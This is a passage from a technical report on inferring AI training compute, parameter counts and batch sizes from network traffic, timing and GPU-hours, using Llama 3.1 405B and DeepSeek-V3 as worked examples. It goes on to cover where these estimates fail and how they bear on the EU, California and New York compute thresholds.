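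No published study appears to go all the way from traffic and timing to parameter count, batch size and total compute. Most work goes in the other direction. Avesani and colleagues and Li and colleagues predict traffic from a known model. *MLSYSIM* (2026), a simulator of machine-learning infrastructure, models this same Llama run, but it starts from the published configuration and takes an efficiency of 42% as an input. Jiang and colleagues do start from traffic, but they infer only the layout and timing.

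Other studies that work backward from measurements classify jobs by type but don't estimate their size. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) measured the electrical current of GPUs in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* and separated training from other work with 97% accuracy. *FLARE: A Wireless Side-Channel Fingerprinting Attack on Federated Learning* (2025) uses encrypted Wi-Fi traffic to distinguish two older types of neural network. *FLINT* (2026) does something similar with 5G signals and reports that coarse traffic statistics can't distinguish modern model families.

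### The published configuration

Most of the inputs come from *The Llama 3 Herd of Models*, which lists three configurations for the 405B model. The example uses the one with 16,384 GPUs and sequences of 8,192 tokens.

| Quantity | Value |
|---|---|
| Accelerators | 16,384 H100s |
| Layout | 128 replicas, each with 16 pipeline stages and 8-way tensor parallelism |
| Layers and width | 126 and 16,384 |
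| Batch | 16 sequences per replica, or 16.8 million tokens in all |
| Speed per accelerator | 400 trillion FLOP per second |
| Training tokens | 15.6 trillion |
| Training compute | 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP |

These figures agree with each other. Multiplying 128 replicas by 16 stages and 8 accelerators gives 16,384 accelerators, and 6ND gives 3.79 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Meta rounds the batch to 16 million tokens, but 2,048 sequences of 8,192 tokens contain 16,777,216. Dividing 400 teraFLOP/s by the H100's 16-bit peak of 989 teraFLOP/s gives a utilization of 40%. Meta lists 41%, probably because it rounded the speed.

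Meta doesn't give the step period, but we can calculate it from the cluster's speed. One step takes 6 × 405 billion × 16.8 million, or 4.08 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, and the cluster performed 6.55 × 10¹⁸ FLOP per second, so a step lasted about 6.2 seconds. It lasted longer if Meta's speed includes the attention arithmetic that 6ND omits. An NVIDIA benchmark guide lists 2.17 × 10¹⁶ FLOP per sequence of 8,192 tokens, 9% more than 6ND, which would make the step 6.8 seconds. Attention adds only 4% according to Kaplan and colleagues' ratio. NVIDIA probably counts attention between all pairs of tokens, including later tokens that the model isn't allowed to use.

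An observer with network logs could measure this period directly. An observer with only a power meter who searched the same range as Kimpson and colleagues might count every step twice, because the step frequency of 0.16 Hz is below that range but its second harmonic, 0.32 Hz, is just inside it.

### Where the monitor has to be

Meta's network had three layers of switches. Each rack held one switch and two servers of eight GPUs each. A second layer connected 192 racks into a pod of 3,072 GPUs, and a third connected eight pods.

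Meta's *Scheduling and Sharding Considerations for Network Efficiency* (2024) describes how the company matched the job to this network by keeping tensor-parallel traffic within a rack and pipeline traffic within a larger zone, and letting only data-parallel traffic travel between buildings. In the Llama run, the eight accelerators that split each layer were in one server, so the tensor-parallel traffic between them never reached a switch. A replica of 128 accelerators filled eight racks, so a monitor on the rack switches would detect both pipeline and data-parallel traffic.

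A monitor on the top layer alone would miss most of the data-parallel traffic. The job needed at least six pods. If each ring of 128 accelerators passed through six pods one after another, only six of its 128 links would cross between pods. The monitor would record less than 5% of the data-parallel bytes, and an observer who mistook them for the total would estimate a model with about 19 billion parameters.

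### Traffic in one step

Each accelerator held about 1/128 of the model, or 3.16 billion parameters, and shared them with 127 counterparts in other replicas. Meta departed from the usual form of sharded data parallelism in two ways. It combined gradients as four-byte numbers to keep training stable, and it kept the fetched parameters in memory after the forward pass so the backward pass didn't have to fetch them again. Each parameter therefore accounted for six bytes of traffic, four for gradients and two for parameters.

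Pipeline traffic is less certain. Each message covers 8,192 tokens with 16,384 two-byte values per token, or 268 MB. The figures below assume that each of the eight accelerators in a stage sends one eighth of each message, as in Narayanan and colleagues' software. According to Chu and colleagues, each group of layers contained one layer, so each accelerator held eight groups and sent 128 forward messages per step.

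| Traffic sent by one accelerator in the middle of the pipeline | Bytes per step |
|---|---|
| Parameter fetch | 6.3 GB |
| Gradient synchronization | 12.6 GB |
| Pipeline, forward | 4.3 GB |
| Pipeline, backward | 4.3 GB |
| Total | 27.4 GB |

The first two rows add up to 18.8 GB of data-parallel traffic, compared with 8.6 GB of pipeline traffic. Chu and colleagues call the two volumes comparable, which supports the assumption that each accelerator sends only a slice of each message. If every accelerator sent full messages, pipeline traffic would be 69 GB.

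Sending all 27.4 GB at 50 GB per second, the speed of each accelerator's network link, takes 0.55 seconds, or 9% of the step. A byte counter read once a minute would show an average of 4.4 GB per second. An observer who multiplied that average by the step period and treated the result as data-parallel traffic would estimate 590 billion parameters, 46% too many.

### Recovering the parameter count

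With the pipeline traffic removed, the observer has 18.8 GB per accelerator and needs k, the number of bytes moved per parameter:

| Assumption | k | Estimated parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Two-byte gradients and one two-byte parameter fetch | 4 | 607 billion |
| Four-byte gradients and one two-byte parameter fetch (correct) | 6 | 405 billion |
| Four-byte gradients and two two-byte parameter fetches | 8 | 304 billion |

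The last assumption is an easy mistake for someone who knows that Meta used fully sharded data parallelism. That method usually fetches the parameters twice per step, according to *FCDP* (2026), which proposes a way to reduce this traffic. Knowing the method's name could therefore make the estimate worse, unless the observer also knew that Meta had skipped the second fetch.

Timing helps narrow the choice. With 16 micro-batches and 16 pipeline stages, Meta's software ran all the forward passes before starting the backward passes. The parameter fetch happens in the first part of the step and gradient synchronization in the second, so an observer with a detailed log could measure the 6.3 GB and the 12.6 GB separately. In both incorrect rows of the table, the parameter and gradient volumes are equal, while in the correct row the gradients take twice as many bytes. But the observer still needs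 to know the number formats, because a model with 810 billion one-byte parameters and two-byte gradients would produce the same two-to-one ratio.

The order of the passes also affects the byte count. Chu and colleagues explain that when the gradients are divided up to save memory, alternating forward and backward passes makes the software combine gradients more than once per step. With two rounds of eight micro-batches, each parameter would account for ten bytes instead of six. An observer who still assumed six would estimate 675 billion parameters.

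Another error is possible late in the run, when Meta trained on sequences of 131,072 tokens. It reduced the number of replicas from 128 to 8 and split each sequence among 16 groups of accelerators. These groups process different parts of the same text with the same parameters, so they also have to combine gradients. As a result, 8 × 16 = 128 accelerators still share each part of the model. An observer who counted gradient partners in the flow records would get the right answer, but one who put the declared eight replicas into the formula would estimate 7.3 trillion parameters, 18 times the true number.

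### Recovering the batch size

To get the batch size from pipeline traffic, the observer first needs the model's width. Narayanan and colleagues' models had widths between 96 and 200 times the number of layers. For a model with 304 to 607 billion parameters, these ratios allow widths from about 13,400 to 21,600. Of the multiples of 1,024 in this range, only 16,384 divides a full message of 268,435,456 bytes into a whole number of tokens (8,192).

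Comparing the links gives the number of micro-batches. The last accelerator in each pipeline sends 112 forward messages back to the first, while the others each send 128 to the next. This ratio of 7 to 8 means that each accelerator holds eight groups of layers, so there are 128/8, or 16, micro-batches. The batch is then 128 replicas × 16 micro-batches × 8,192 tokens, or 16.8 million tokens, if activations take two bytes each. One-byte activations would double the batch but imply an implausibly high utilization of 81%.

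The same measurements can correct the parameter count. The pipeline has 16 × 8, or 128, groups of layers. Dividing each candidate parameter count by 12h² gives the number of layers it implies at a width of 16,384:

| Estimated parameters | Implied layers | Implied utilization |
|---|---|---|
| 607 billion | 189 | 61% |
| 405 billion | 126 | 40% |
| 304 billion | 94 | 30% |

With 94 layers, more than a quarter of the groups would be empty. With 189, about half the groups would hold two layers and the rest one, which would unbalance the pipeline. Only a count of 126 fits almost exactly. Meta originally planned 128 layers and removed one from each end of the pipeline, because the accelerators there also convert between tokens and vectors.

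This check works partly by luck, because Llama has fewer attention parameters and more feed-forward parameters than the standard design, and the two differences nearly cancel. The total is 11.9h² parameters per layer instead of 12h². The check also requires exact message sizes.

Step time gives a rougher estimate. With 6.2-second steps, 405 billion parameters and an assumed 40% utilization, the estimated batch size is 16.6 million tokens. The close match isn't independent evidence, because the step period here was calculated from Meta's reported speed. The estimate would be 12.4 million tokens at 30% utilization and 20.7 million at 50%. At 40% utilization, assuming 607 billion parameters would give 11.1 million tokens and assuming 304 billion would give 22.1 million, but the compute per step would be the same in both cases.

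### Total compute from GPU-hours

The model card in Meta's *Llama 3.1 8B*, which covers the whole model family, lists 30.84 million H100-hours for the 405B model, equal to 78 days on 16,384 chips. At full 16-bit speed, the chips could have performed 1.10 × 10²⁶ FLOP in those hours.

| Assumed utilization | Estimated compute (FLOP) | Compared with 3.8 × 10²⁵ |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 2.2 × 10²⁵ | 42% too low |
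| 30% | 3.3 × 10²⁵ | 13% too low |
| 40% | 4.4 × 10²⁵ | 16% too high |
| 50% | 5.5 × 10²⁵ | 44% too high |

An outsider would have had good reason to choose 40%. In slides on distributed training, Narayanan reports 41% for Nemotron-4 340B, a model of similar size trained on 6,144 GPUs. But other large runs are less efficient. Meta (2026) reports 20% to 25% for GEM, the model behind its advertising recommendations, even after doubling its training efficiency.

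The reported compute and GPU-hours imply an average utilization of 35%, below the 38% to 43% that Meta measured during training. At 6.2 seconds per step, training on 15.6 trillion tokens would have taken 26.3 million GPU-hours, which leaves 15% of the reported total unexplained. Interruptions account for some of this. The job stopped 466 times in one 54-day period, but Meta reports that more than 90% of the elapsed time went into useful training. If attention computation lengthened each step to 6.8 seconds, training would have taken 28.7 million GPU-hours, leaving 7% for interruptions and other losses. That would fit both of Meta's figures, but Meta doesn't say which operations its reported speed counts.

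To count operations instead of chip time, an observer needs to know the batch size throughout the run. Meta began with batches of 4 million tokens, soon doubled them to 8 million, and doubled them again to 16 million after 2.87 trillion tokens. This schedule implies about 1.1 million steps. An observer who measured the batch size late in the run and multiplied it by the number of steps would get 18.5 trillion tokens instead of 15.6 trillion. Monitoring the pipeline traffic throughout the run would avoid this error, because the traffic doubled with the batch size.

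### The errors in order of size

The table ranks the mistakes by their effect on the estimate, taking each one alone.

| Mistake | Estimate affected | Error |
|---|---|---|
| Using eight replicas in the formula for the long-context stage | Parameters | 18 times too high |
| Monitoring only the top layer of switches | Parameters | About 95% too low |
| Assuming 8-bit arithmetic | Compute from GPU-hours | 2 times too high |
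| Assuming four or eight bytes per parameter instead of six | Parameters | 50% too high or 25% too low |
| Including pipeline traffic | Parameters | 46% too high |
| Assuming 30% to 50% utilization | Compute from GPU-hours | 13% too low to 44% too high |
| Counting all three Llama 3.1 models as one run | Compute from GPU-hours | 27% too high |
| Applying the final batch size to every step | Compute from operations | 18% too high |
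| Leaving out attention | Compute from operations | Up to 7% too low |
| Measuring the step period at one time of day | Compute from operations | 1% to 2% either way |
| Miscounting the 128 replicas by one | Parameters | Less than 1% either way |

The 7% for attention uses Kaplan and colleagues' ratio and assumes that all 800 billion tokens of long-context training used the longest sequences, so the true figure is lower. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* reports the variation by time of day and attributes it to midday heat slowing the chips.

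The two largest errors affect only the parameter count, and complete flow records would prevent both. Utilization is harder to estimate without clean pipeline traffic.

### The result against compute limits

The parameter count could be anywhere from 304 to 607 billion, but there is much less doubt about whether training compute exceeded 10²⁵ FLOP. The estimate from GPU-hours doesn't use the parameter count, and it falls below 10²⁵ FLOP only if average utilization was under 9.1%. Even at GEM's 20%, the total would be more than 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

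Counting operations leads to the same conclusion. With the correct 15.6 trillion tokens, 304 billion parameters would give 2.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP and 607 billion would give 5.7 × 10²⁵, both between 10²⁵ and 10²⁶.

The chip-hour ceiling is 1.10 × 10²⁶ FLOP in 16-bit arithmetic, so it isn't enough on its own to show that the run stayed below 10²⁶. But exceeding that limit would have taken an average utilization of 91%, and Epoch AI gives 30% to 50% as typical for large training runs. Even at 75%, the total would be 8.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

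That margin depends on knowing that Meta trained in 16-bit arithmetic. An 8-bit run, with twice the peak speed, could have passed 10²⁶ FLOP in the same GPU-hours at 46% utilization, which large training runs sometimes reach.

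## Models and training methods for which the estimate fails

The formulas suit Llama 3.1 405B well because every token uses every parameter, every parameter changes and the replicas synchronize at every step, and most of the useful traffic crosses the network between machines. Many current training runs violate at least one of these conditions.

### Total and active parameters in DeepSeek-V3

DeepSeek-V3, which DeepSeek released in December 2024, is a mixture-of-experts model with 671 billion parameters, but it uses only about 37 billion of them for each token. In most of its layers, a small network called the router picks 8 of 256 experts for each token, and one more expert processes every token. DeepSeek trained the model on 14.8 trillion tokens and reports that pretraining took 2.664 million GPU-hours on H800s, which have the same peak speed as H100s.

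The formula 6ND gives the right training compute, 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, when N counts only the model's 37 billion active parameters. Counting all 671 billion gives 6.0 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which is 18 times too high and wrongly puts the model above the 10²⁵ threshold.

*Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (Zhao, Deng and colleagues, 2025) gives DeepSeek's count of about 250 billion FLOP per token, or 3.7 × 10²⁴ in total. This is 13% more than 6ND, and attention explains the difference. The paper lists a training speed of 385 teraFLOP/s per GPU if each token attends only to earlier ones, and 432 if all pairs of tokens are counted. Counting all pairs doubles the attention arithmetic and raises the total by 12%, so attention must take about 30 billion of the 250 billion FLOP. The remaining 220 billion is close to 6 × 37 billion.

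| Method | FLOP | Position relative to 10²⁵ |
|---|---|---|
| 6ND with total parameters | 6.0 × 10²⁵ | Above |
| 6ND with active parameters | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | Below |
| DeepSeek's count per token | 3.7 × 10²⁴ | Below |
| Chip-hour ceiling, 16-bit | 9.5 × 10²⁴ | Just below |
| Chip-hour ceiling, 8-bit | 1.9 × 10²⁵ | Above |

The chip-hour ceiling doesn't use the parameter count, so it avoids the error and can be used to detect it. The figure of 6.0 × 10²⁵ FLOP is six times what the chips could have performed in 16-bit arithmetic and three times what they could have in 8-bit.

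But DeepSeek did much of the arithmetic in 8-bit numbers, which doubles the ceiling and raises it above the threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP. An observer who knew only the chip-hours and allowed for 8-bit arithmetic could not rule out a run of that size.

Such a run would have needed to reach 53% of the 8-bit peak, which is unlikely. NVIDIA's *Scalable Training of Mixture-of-Experts Models with Megatron Core* (2026) reports that a carefully tuned benchmark of the same model reached 368 teraFLOP/s per H100 and 1,048 per GB200, or 19% and 21% of the 8-bit peaks. It puts the gain from 8-bit arithmetic at only 10% to 25% for large mixture-of-experts models. An observer who wants a best guess rather than a ceiling would therefore do better to assume the 16-bit peak and a normal utilization. A utilization of 35% gives 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

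The published GPU-hours may themselves be a little low. Zhao and colleagues report a training speed of 272.8 billion tokens per day on 2,048 GPUs. At that speed, 14.8 trillion tokens take 2.667 million GPU-hours, within about 0.1% of the published total. That total leaves no time for crashes or restarts, so DeepSeek may have calculated it from the training speed.

### Why gradient traffic can't give the active count

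Every expert has gradients, so gradient traffic depends on the total parameter count. An observer can't convert the total to the active count with a standard ratio, because the ratio varies between models. xAI's Grok-1 uses a quarter of its parameters for each token (Liao, Sun et al., *MixNet*, 2025), so its ratio of total to active parameters is 4. The ratio is 11 for DeepSeek-V2 and 18 for DeepSeek-V3.

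Using pipeline traffic would reduce the error, but the error would still be large. An observer who assumed DeepSeek-V3 was a dense model of standard proportions would expect a width between about 17,500 and 22,400, but the true width is 7,168. The batch estimate would therefore be two to three times too low, which would reduce the overestimate of compute from 18 times to six to seven times. The implied utilization would still be over 200%, so the observer would know something was wrong.

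Recovering even the total is harder than for a dense model, because different parts of the model have different numbers of copies. The layer sizes in *Memory Analysis on the Training Course of DeepSeek Models* (2025) show that most of the parameters are in the routed experts. Each expert has three matrices of 7,168 by 2,048, or 44 million parameters. There are 256 routed experts in each of 58 layers, so they have 654 billion parameters in total, and the rest of the model has 17 billion. A token uses 8/256 of the 654 billion, or about 20 billion, and nearly all of the other 17 billion, which gives the figure of 37 billion.

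NVIDIA's benchmark on 1,024 H100s had eight pipeline stages of 128 accelerators each. Within a stage, the software spread the experts over 64 accelerators, so there were two copies of each expert. It split the other parameters only two ways, so there were 64 copies of those. If each parameter accounts for four bytes of traffic (two for gradients and two for updated parameters), the total per step is:

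- Routed experts: (2 − 1) × 4 × 654 billion = 2.6 TB
- Everything else: (64 − 1) × 4 × 17 billion = 4.3 TB

The 17 billion parameters outside the experts cause more gradient traffic than the 654 billion in them. An observer who put the combined 6.9 TB into the formula would estimate 27 billion parameters if they assumed 64 replicas and 1.7 trillion if they assumed two. Detailed flow records might prevent this mistake, because the expert gradients travel between pairs of accelerators and the rest travel around groups of 64. Avesani and colleagues point out that technical reports often leave out the parallel layout, so the observer would have to infer it from the records.

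### What expert-routing traffic adds

The experts in a layer are usually on different accelerators, which is called expert parallelism. The software sends each token's vector to the accelerators that hold its chosen experts (dispatch) and then returns the results (combine). The backward pass repeats both exchanges.

In DeepSeek-V3, dispatch uses one byte per value and combine uses two. Dispatching and combining eight copies of a 7,168-value vector therefore takes 172 KB per token in each layer. The backward pass adds the same amount, so the total over 58 layers is about 20 MB per token.

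Less than this crosses the network because, as Zhao and colleagues explain, the software sends a token only once to each machine and forwards it to other experts there over internal links. The router also limits each token to four machines, which cuts the network traffic to 10 MB per token or less. If the same limits applied in NVIDIA's benchmark, which processed 33.6 million tokens per step, routing would produce up to 335 TB per step, almost 50 times the gradient traffic.

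Expert routing also made up a large share of traffic in other measured models. Liao and colleagues profiled three mixture-of-experts models and found that routing accounted for 30% of all traffic in Mixtral 8×7B and more than 80% in the other two. In Mixtral, pipeline and data-parallel traffic together accounted for less than 6%.

The amount of routing traffic varies because the router chooses experts for each token. On a production cluster of 128 H800s, Liao and colleagues found that the load on each expert changed from step to step and that a few pairs of GPUs carried most of the traffic. Li and colleagues' estimates were within about 5% for dense models, but within 8% to 10% for the routing volume of a 1.3-billion-parameter model. Each token in that model could use one or two experts, and more tokens used two as training went on, so the traffic grew even though the batch size stayed the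 same.

Jiang and colleagues' method could label routing traffic as data-parallel because the traffic's flows vary in size. Counting that traffic as gradients would make the parameter estimate for NVIDIA's benchmark about 50 times too high.

An observer who recognized the routing traffic could learn something useful from it. Li and colleagues found that the four exchanges in a layer have the same pattern, except that dispatch and combine reverse the direction, so the traffic is fairly easy to identify. Its volume grows with the number of tokens and the number of experts each token uses, and so does the arithmetic. Let f be the inner width of an expert (2,048 in DeepSeek-V3) and h the width of the model. Sending one token to one expert and back, in both passes, takes 6h bytes. The expert has 3hf parameters, so it performs 18hf FLOP for that token. The ratio is:

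Expert FLOP / routing bytes = 3f

The number of tokens, the number of layers, the model's width and the number of experts chosen all cancel out of the ratio of compute to traffic. For DeepSeek-V3, 20 MB per token at 6,144 FLOP per byte gives 123 billion FLOP per token, or about 6 × 20 billion. But the observer would have to know f, the number formats and how many duplicate copies the software avoided sending. An observer who didn't know about the four-machine limit would get half that result. The ratio also leaves out the half of the arithmetic done outside the routed experts.

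### Scale-up domains that hide the traffic

Newer hardware can remove most of this traffic from the network, because a GB200's scale-up domain is a rack of 72 accelerators, while an H100's is a machine of eight. NVIDIA ran the DeepSeek-V3 benchmark on both:

| | 1,024 H100s | 256 GB200s |
|---|---|---|
| Pipeline stages | 8 | 4 |
| Copies of each routed expert | 2 | 1 |
| Copies of other parameters | 64 | 64 |
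| Expert routing | Spans eight machines | Stays inside a rack |
| Gradient synchronization | Crosses the network | Stays inside a rack |
| Pipeline transfers | Cross the network | Cross between racks |

On the GB200s, each pipeline stage has 64 accelerators and fits in one rack. Each routed expert has only one copy, so the expert gradients don't need synchronizing. The other parameters have 64 copies, all in the same rack. A monitor on the data-center network would therefore record no gradient traffic from a model with 671 billion parameters. It would still record the pipeline transfers, and an observer could use them to calculate the batch size multiplied by the width, but not the parameter count.

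With dense models, the observer loses different information. NVIDIA estimates that training Llama 405B takes about 12.9 TB of memory, and 72 GB200s have 13.8 TB in total. A full replica could therefore just fit in one rack, whereas Meta spread each replica over 16 machines. Pipeline traffic would then stay inside the rack, and the observer would lose the best evidence of batch size. Gradients would still travel between racks, so the observer could estimate the parameter count.

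A rack could hold several replicas of a smaller model. By NVIDIA's figures, parameters, gradients and optimizer state take 18 bytes per parameter, so a 70-billion-parameter model needs about 1.3 TB plus memory for activations. Suppose 16 racks hold four replicas each. If the replicas in each rack combine their gradients first, the network between racks carries only the traffic of 16 participants. An observer who used the true number of replicas, 64, would estimate less than a quarter of the model's real size. Treating each rack as a single replica would give the correct size. The same method would overestimate the size by only 5% if all 64 replicas formed one ring that passed through each rack once.

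A job that fits in one rack may produce no training traffic on the network, but a rack of 72 GB300s would take 324 days at full 8-bit speed to perform 10²⁵ FLOP.

### Adapters and frozen parameters

Developers often adapt an existing model without changing most of its parameters. In low-rank adaptation (LoRA), they freeze each large matrix and train two thin matrices whose product is added to it as a correction. The first thin matrix has *r* columns and the second has *r* rows, where *r* is called the rank. If the frozen matrix has *a* rows and *b* columns, the two thin matrices, together called the adapter, have *r* × (*a* + *b*) parameters.

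A standard transformer layer of width h has four matrices of h by h and two of h by 4h. Adapters on all six have 18rh parameters, compared with 12h² in the layer itself, so the trained share is:

18rh / 12h² = 1.5 × r/h

In a model with a width of 8,192, low-rank adapters of rank 16 have about 0.29% as many parameters as the full model. If only the adapters of a 70-billion-parameter model were trained, the replicas would synchronize gradients for about 205 million parameters, and an observer would estimate the model's size at 205 million.

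Adapter training reduces compute much less than it reduces traffic. It saves only 2 of the usual 6 FLOP per parameter per token, by not computing gradients for the frozen parameters. The backward pass still has to carry gradients through the frozen layers to reach the adapters. Training therefore takes about 4 × 70 billion FLOP per token, and an observer who calculated 6 × 205 million would be about 230 times too low. If the developer trains only the last few layers, the backward pass can stop early, and the frozen layers need only 2 FLOP per parameter per token.

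An observer who could see pipeline traffic would notice the mistake, because a total of 205 million parameters and messages with 8,192 values per token would imply a model with a quarter of a layer. The step-time equation would also give an implausible batch size of about 900 million tokens, when the true batch is 4 million.

Adapter training usually involves little data, so a large error in relative terms may be small in FLOP.

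### Infrequent synchronization and compression

DiLoCo, which Google DeepMind researchers proposed in 2023, is a method for training over slow connections, such as those between distant data centers. Each group of accelerators independently trains its own copy of the model for many steps, often hundreds, before the groups combine their changes.

Suppose eight groups train a 70-billion-parameter model with 10-second steps and synchronize every 500 steps, or once every 83 minutes. With two-byte numbers, each group sends 245 GB per synchronization, an average of 49 MB per second. Synchronizing every step would require 24.5 GB per second.

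The effect on the estimate depends on how the observer measures the step:

- With the true step period, perhaps from a power meter, and the average traffic per step, the observer would estimate 140 million parameters, 500 times too few.
- If the observer took the 83-minute interval for the step period, the parameter count would be right, but the batch would look 500 times too large. A true batch of 19 million tokens would appear as almost 10 billion. The number of steps would be 500 times too small, so the total number of tokens would still be right.
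- Combining the batch from the 83-minute interval with the number of steps from the power meter would make the compute estimate 500 times too high. It would then be far above the chip-hour ceiling.

These errors arise when the only gradient traffic the observer can see is between groups. If each group contains several replicas on different machines, those replicas normally still synchronize at every step, and their traffic gives the right parameter count and step period.

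More seriously, the observer may not realize that the groups belong to one job. A one-minute log like the one Jiang and colleagues used would usually contain no exchange between groups. For example, 16,384 H100s could run for 50 days as eight groups of 2,048. Each group would have a 16-bit ceiling of 8.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which is below 10²⁵, but the ceiling for all eight would be 7.0 × 10²⁵. An observer who counted them as separate jobs would set the upper limit eight times too low. To avoid this, the observer would need records covering at least one full interval between exchanges, and every provider involved would have to share them.

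Scher and Thiergart consider this one of the main difficulties in verifying a treaty, because inspectors might have to monitor even sites with about 5,000 chips.

Compression adds another unknown factor. If the groups sent their changes as 4-bit numbers instead of 16-bit ones, average traffic would fall by another factor of four, making it 2,000 times lower than with ordinary synchronization. An observer who knew the interval but not the compression would estimate 17.5 billion parameters instead of 70 billion. Some methods send only the largest changes, so the number of bytes has no fixed relation to the size of the model.

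Compression also adds overhead, so an observer shouldn't assume that every developer compresses its traffic as much as possible. Zhao and colleagues tested a logarithmic number format for expert-routing traffic. With 10 bits per value, it was about as accurate as 16-bit numbers, but they decided against it because encoding and decoding could have added 50% to 100% overhead.

Developers use all of these methods for ordinary engineering reasons, but one who tried to mislead an observer could make traffic-based estimates even less reliable.

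### Reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, the model writes answers to problems, a program or another model scores them, and training makes the higher-scoring answers more likely. Writing the answers takes computation but produces no gradients.

Generating a token requires only a forward pass, which takes 2 FLOP per active parameter, while training on it takes 6. If the model trains once on every token it generates, generation accounts for a quarter of the total computation. If the developer discards some answers, that share rises to 57% with four generated tokens for every one used in training, and to 77% with ten. An observer who counted only the tokens in training steps would underestimate the total by these percentages.

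In reinforcement learning, generation takes a larger share of the chip time than of the arithmetic. The model writes one token at a time, so its speed depends mainly on how fast the chip can read its memory, according to Zhao and colleagues, who call generation speed a critical bottleneck. Suppose chips reach 5% utilization during generation and 30% during training, and the model generates one token for each token it trains on. Generation would then take two thirds of the time but use only a quarter of the FLOP. Average utilization would be 13%, so an observer who assumed 40% would overestimate the compute by a factor of three.

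The stages after pretraining, including reinforcement learning, took only about 124,000 of DeepSeek-V3's 2.788 million GPU-hours, or 4%. The share is probably larger for later reasoning models, for which NVIDIA describes reinforcement learning as a critical part of training.

The traffic is also harder to interpret because, according to NVIDIA, the software often runs generation and training in turn on the same GPUs. The time between gradient synchronizations then includes both, so using it in the step-time equation would count generation as training and overestimate the batch. This time also varies because answers differ in length. NVIDIA reports maximum lengths of 128,000 or even a million tokens, with averages of a quarter to a half of the maximum.

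After each update, the software also has to give the new parameters to the program that generates the answers. If this adds two bytes of network traffic per parameter in each replica, an observer who expected four bytes of gradient traffic per parameter would see six and estimate a model 50% too large.

Some developers generate answers on separate accelerators that never take part in gradient synchronization. An observer who counted only the accelerators that exchange gradients would miss them. If 2,048 accelerators trained the model and another 4,096 generated text for it, the ceiling would cover only a third of the total. To keep the ceiling valid, the observer would have to include every accelerator that receives new parameters from the training job or sends text to it.

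## What compute thresholds demand of an estimate

The closer a model's true training compute is to a legal threshold, the more accurate an estimate of it has to be. An error of 50% makes no difference for a model at a hundredth of the threshold, but it can wrongly put a model that is just below the threshold above it.

### The limits in late 2026

| Rule | Training compute | Status in December 2026 |
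|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, models with systemic risk | Above 10²⁵ FLOP | In force, with fines possible since August 2026 |
| EU guidelines, general-purpose models | Above 10²³ FLOP | Indicative, not binding |
| California's SB 53 | Above 10²⁶ operations | In force |
| New York's RAISE Act | Above 10²⁶ operations | Takes effect on January 1, 2027 |
| US Executive Order 14110 | Above 10²⁶ operations | Revoked in January 2025 |

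Under the AI Act, a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP is presumed to match the most advanced models and so to pose systemic risk. Its developer must evaluate the model, report serious incidents and protect it against cyberattacks. The developer can contest the presumption, and the European Commission can designate models below the limit as posing systemic risk. The rules became enforceable on August 2, 2026, as Euronews reported in *EU rules on AI models become enforceable. What's going to change?* (2026). The Commission also uses a lower figure, 10²³ FLOP, to help decide whether a model that generates language, or generates images or video from text, is general-purpose.

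The EU may raise its threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP. In February 2026, *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (LexisNexis, 2026) listed a review of the threshold among the Commission's priorities for the year. In April, *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported that the Commission had not committed to an update, although tens of models were expected to pass the threshold within months. The EU amended other parts of the AI Act in 2026, but in October *Explaining frontier model* (Rijo, 2026) still gave the same threshold.

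California's law counts compute from the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification, according to Orrick's *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025). It covers developers who have used this much compute or intend to, and adds duties for those with annual revenue above $500 million, according to the California Department of Technology's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* page. By January 1, 2027, and every year after that, the department must recommend whether to update these definitions.

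New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 and an amended version in March 2026. The original threshold required both 10²⁶ operations and a compute cost of more than $100 million. The final version instead uses California's definition of a covered model, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* reports that the amendment also made revenue, not compute, the test for a "large frontier developer". Illinois has also passed a frontier-AI law, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

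President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 required developers to report training runs above 10²⁶ operations. In January 2024, the Commerce Department proposed that cloud providers, who see a customer's job only from outside, verify the identity of foreign customers and report those who trained large models that could help with cyberattacks. The department had not finalized the rule when President Trump revoked the executive order on January 20, 2025. The EU, California and New York leave the estimate of training compute to the developer.

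David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, objected to a proposed federal threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP because it could burden smaller developers (EconoTimes, *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs*). He put the leading models at about 10²⁷ FLOP.

### How developers make the estimate in the EU

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) let developers choose between a hardware-based method, which uses chip time and utilization, and an architecture-based method, which counts the model's operations. Developers may use any other method if, in their best judgment, the true figure is within 30% of their estimate. They must document their assumptions.

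The developer makes the estimate before the large pretraining run starts. The Commission reasons that a developer has to reserve the chips in advance and so can already tell roughly how much compute the model will use. If the estimate is above 10²⁵ FLOP, the developer has to notify the Commission within two weeks and give the figure to two significant digits. If it is below, the developer has to track compute throughout the model's development and use, and notify the Commission if the total is going to pass the threshold.

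Suppose a developer plans to train a dense model with 100 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens. By 6ND, this takes 9.0 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which is below the 10²⁵ threshold, so no notification is due yet. But with a 30% margin of error, the true figure could be from 6.3 × 10²⁴ to 1.17 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Even if the estimate is exact, another 10²⁴ FLOP of reinforcement learning or other later training would bring the total to the threshold.

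The developer can make this estimate because it knows the planned number of parameters and tokens. An outsider who knows only the chip-hours has to assume a utilization. Assuming 35% gives a compute estimate accurate to within 30% only if the true utilization is between about 25% and 46%. Llama 3.1 405B averaged 35%, which is within this range, but *Beam*'s pretraining was below it, at about 13%.

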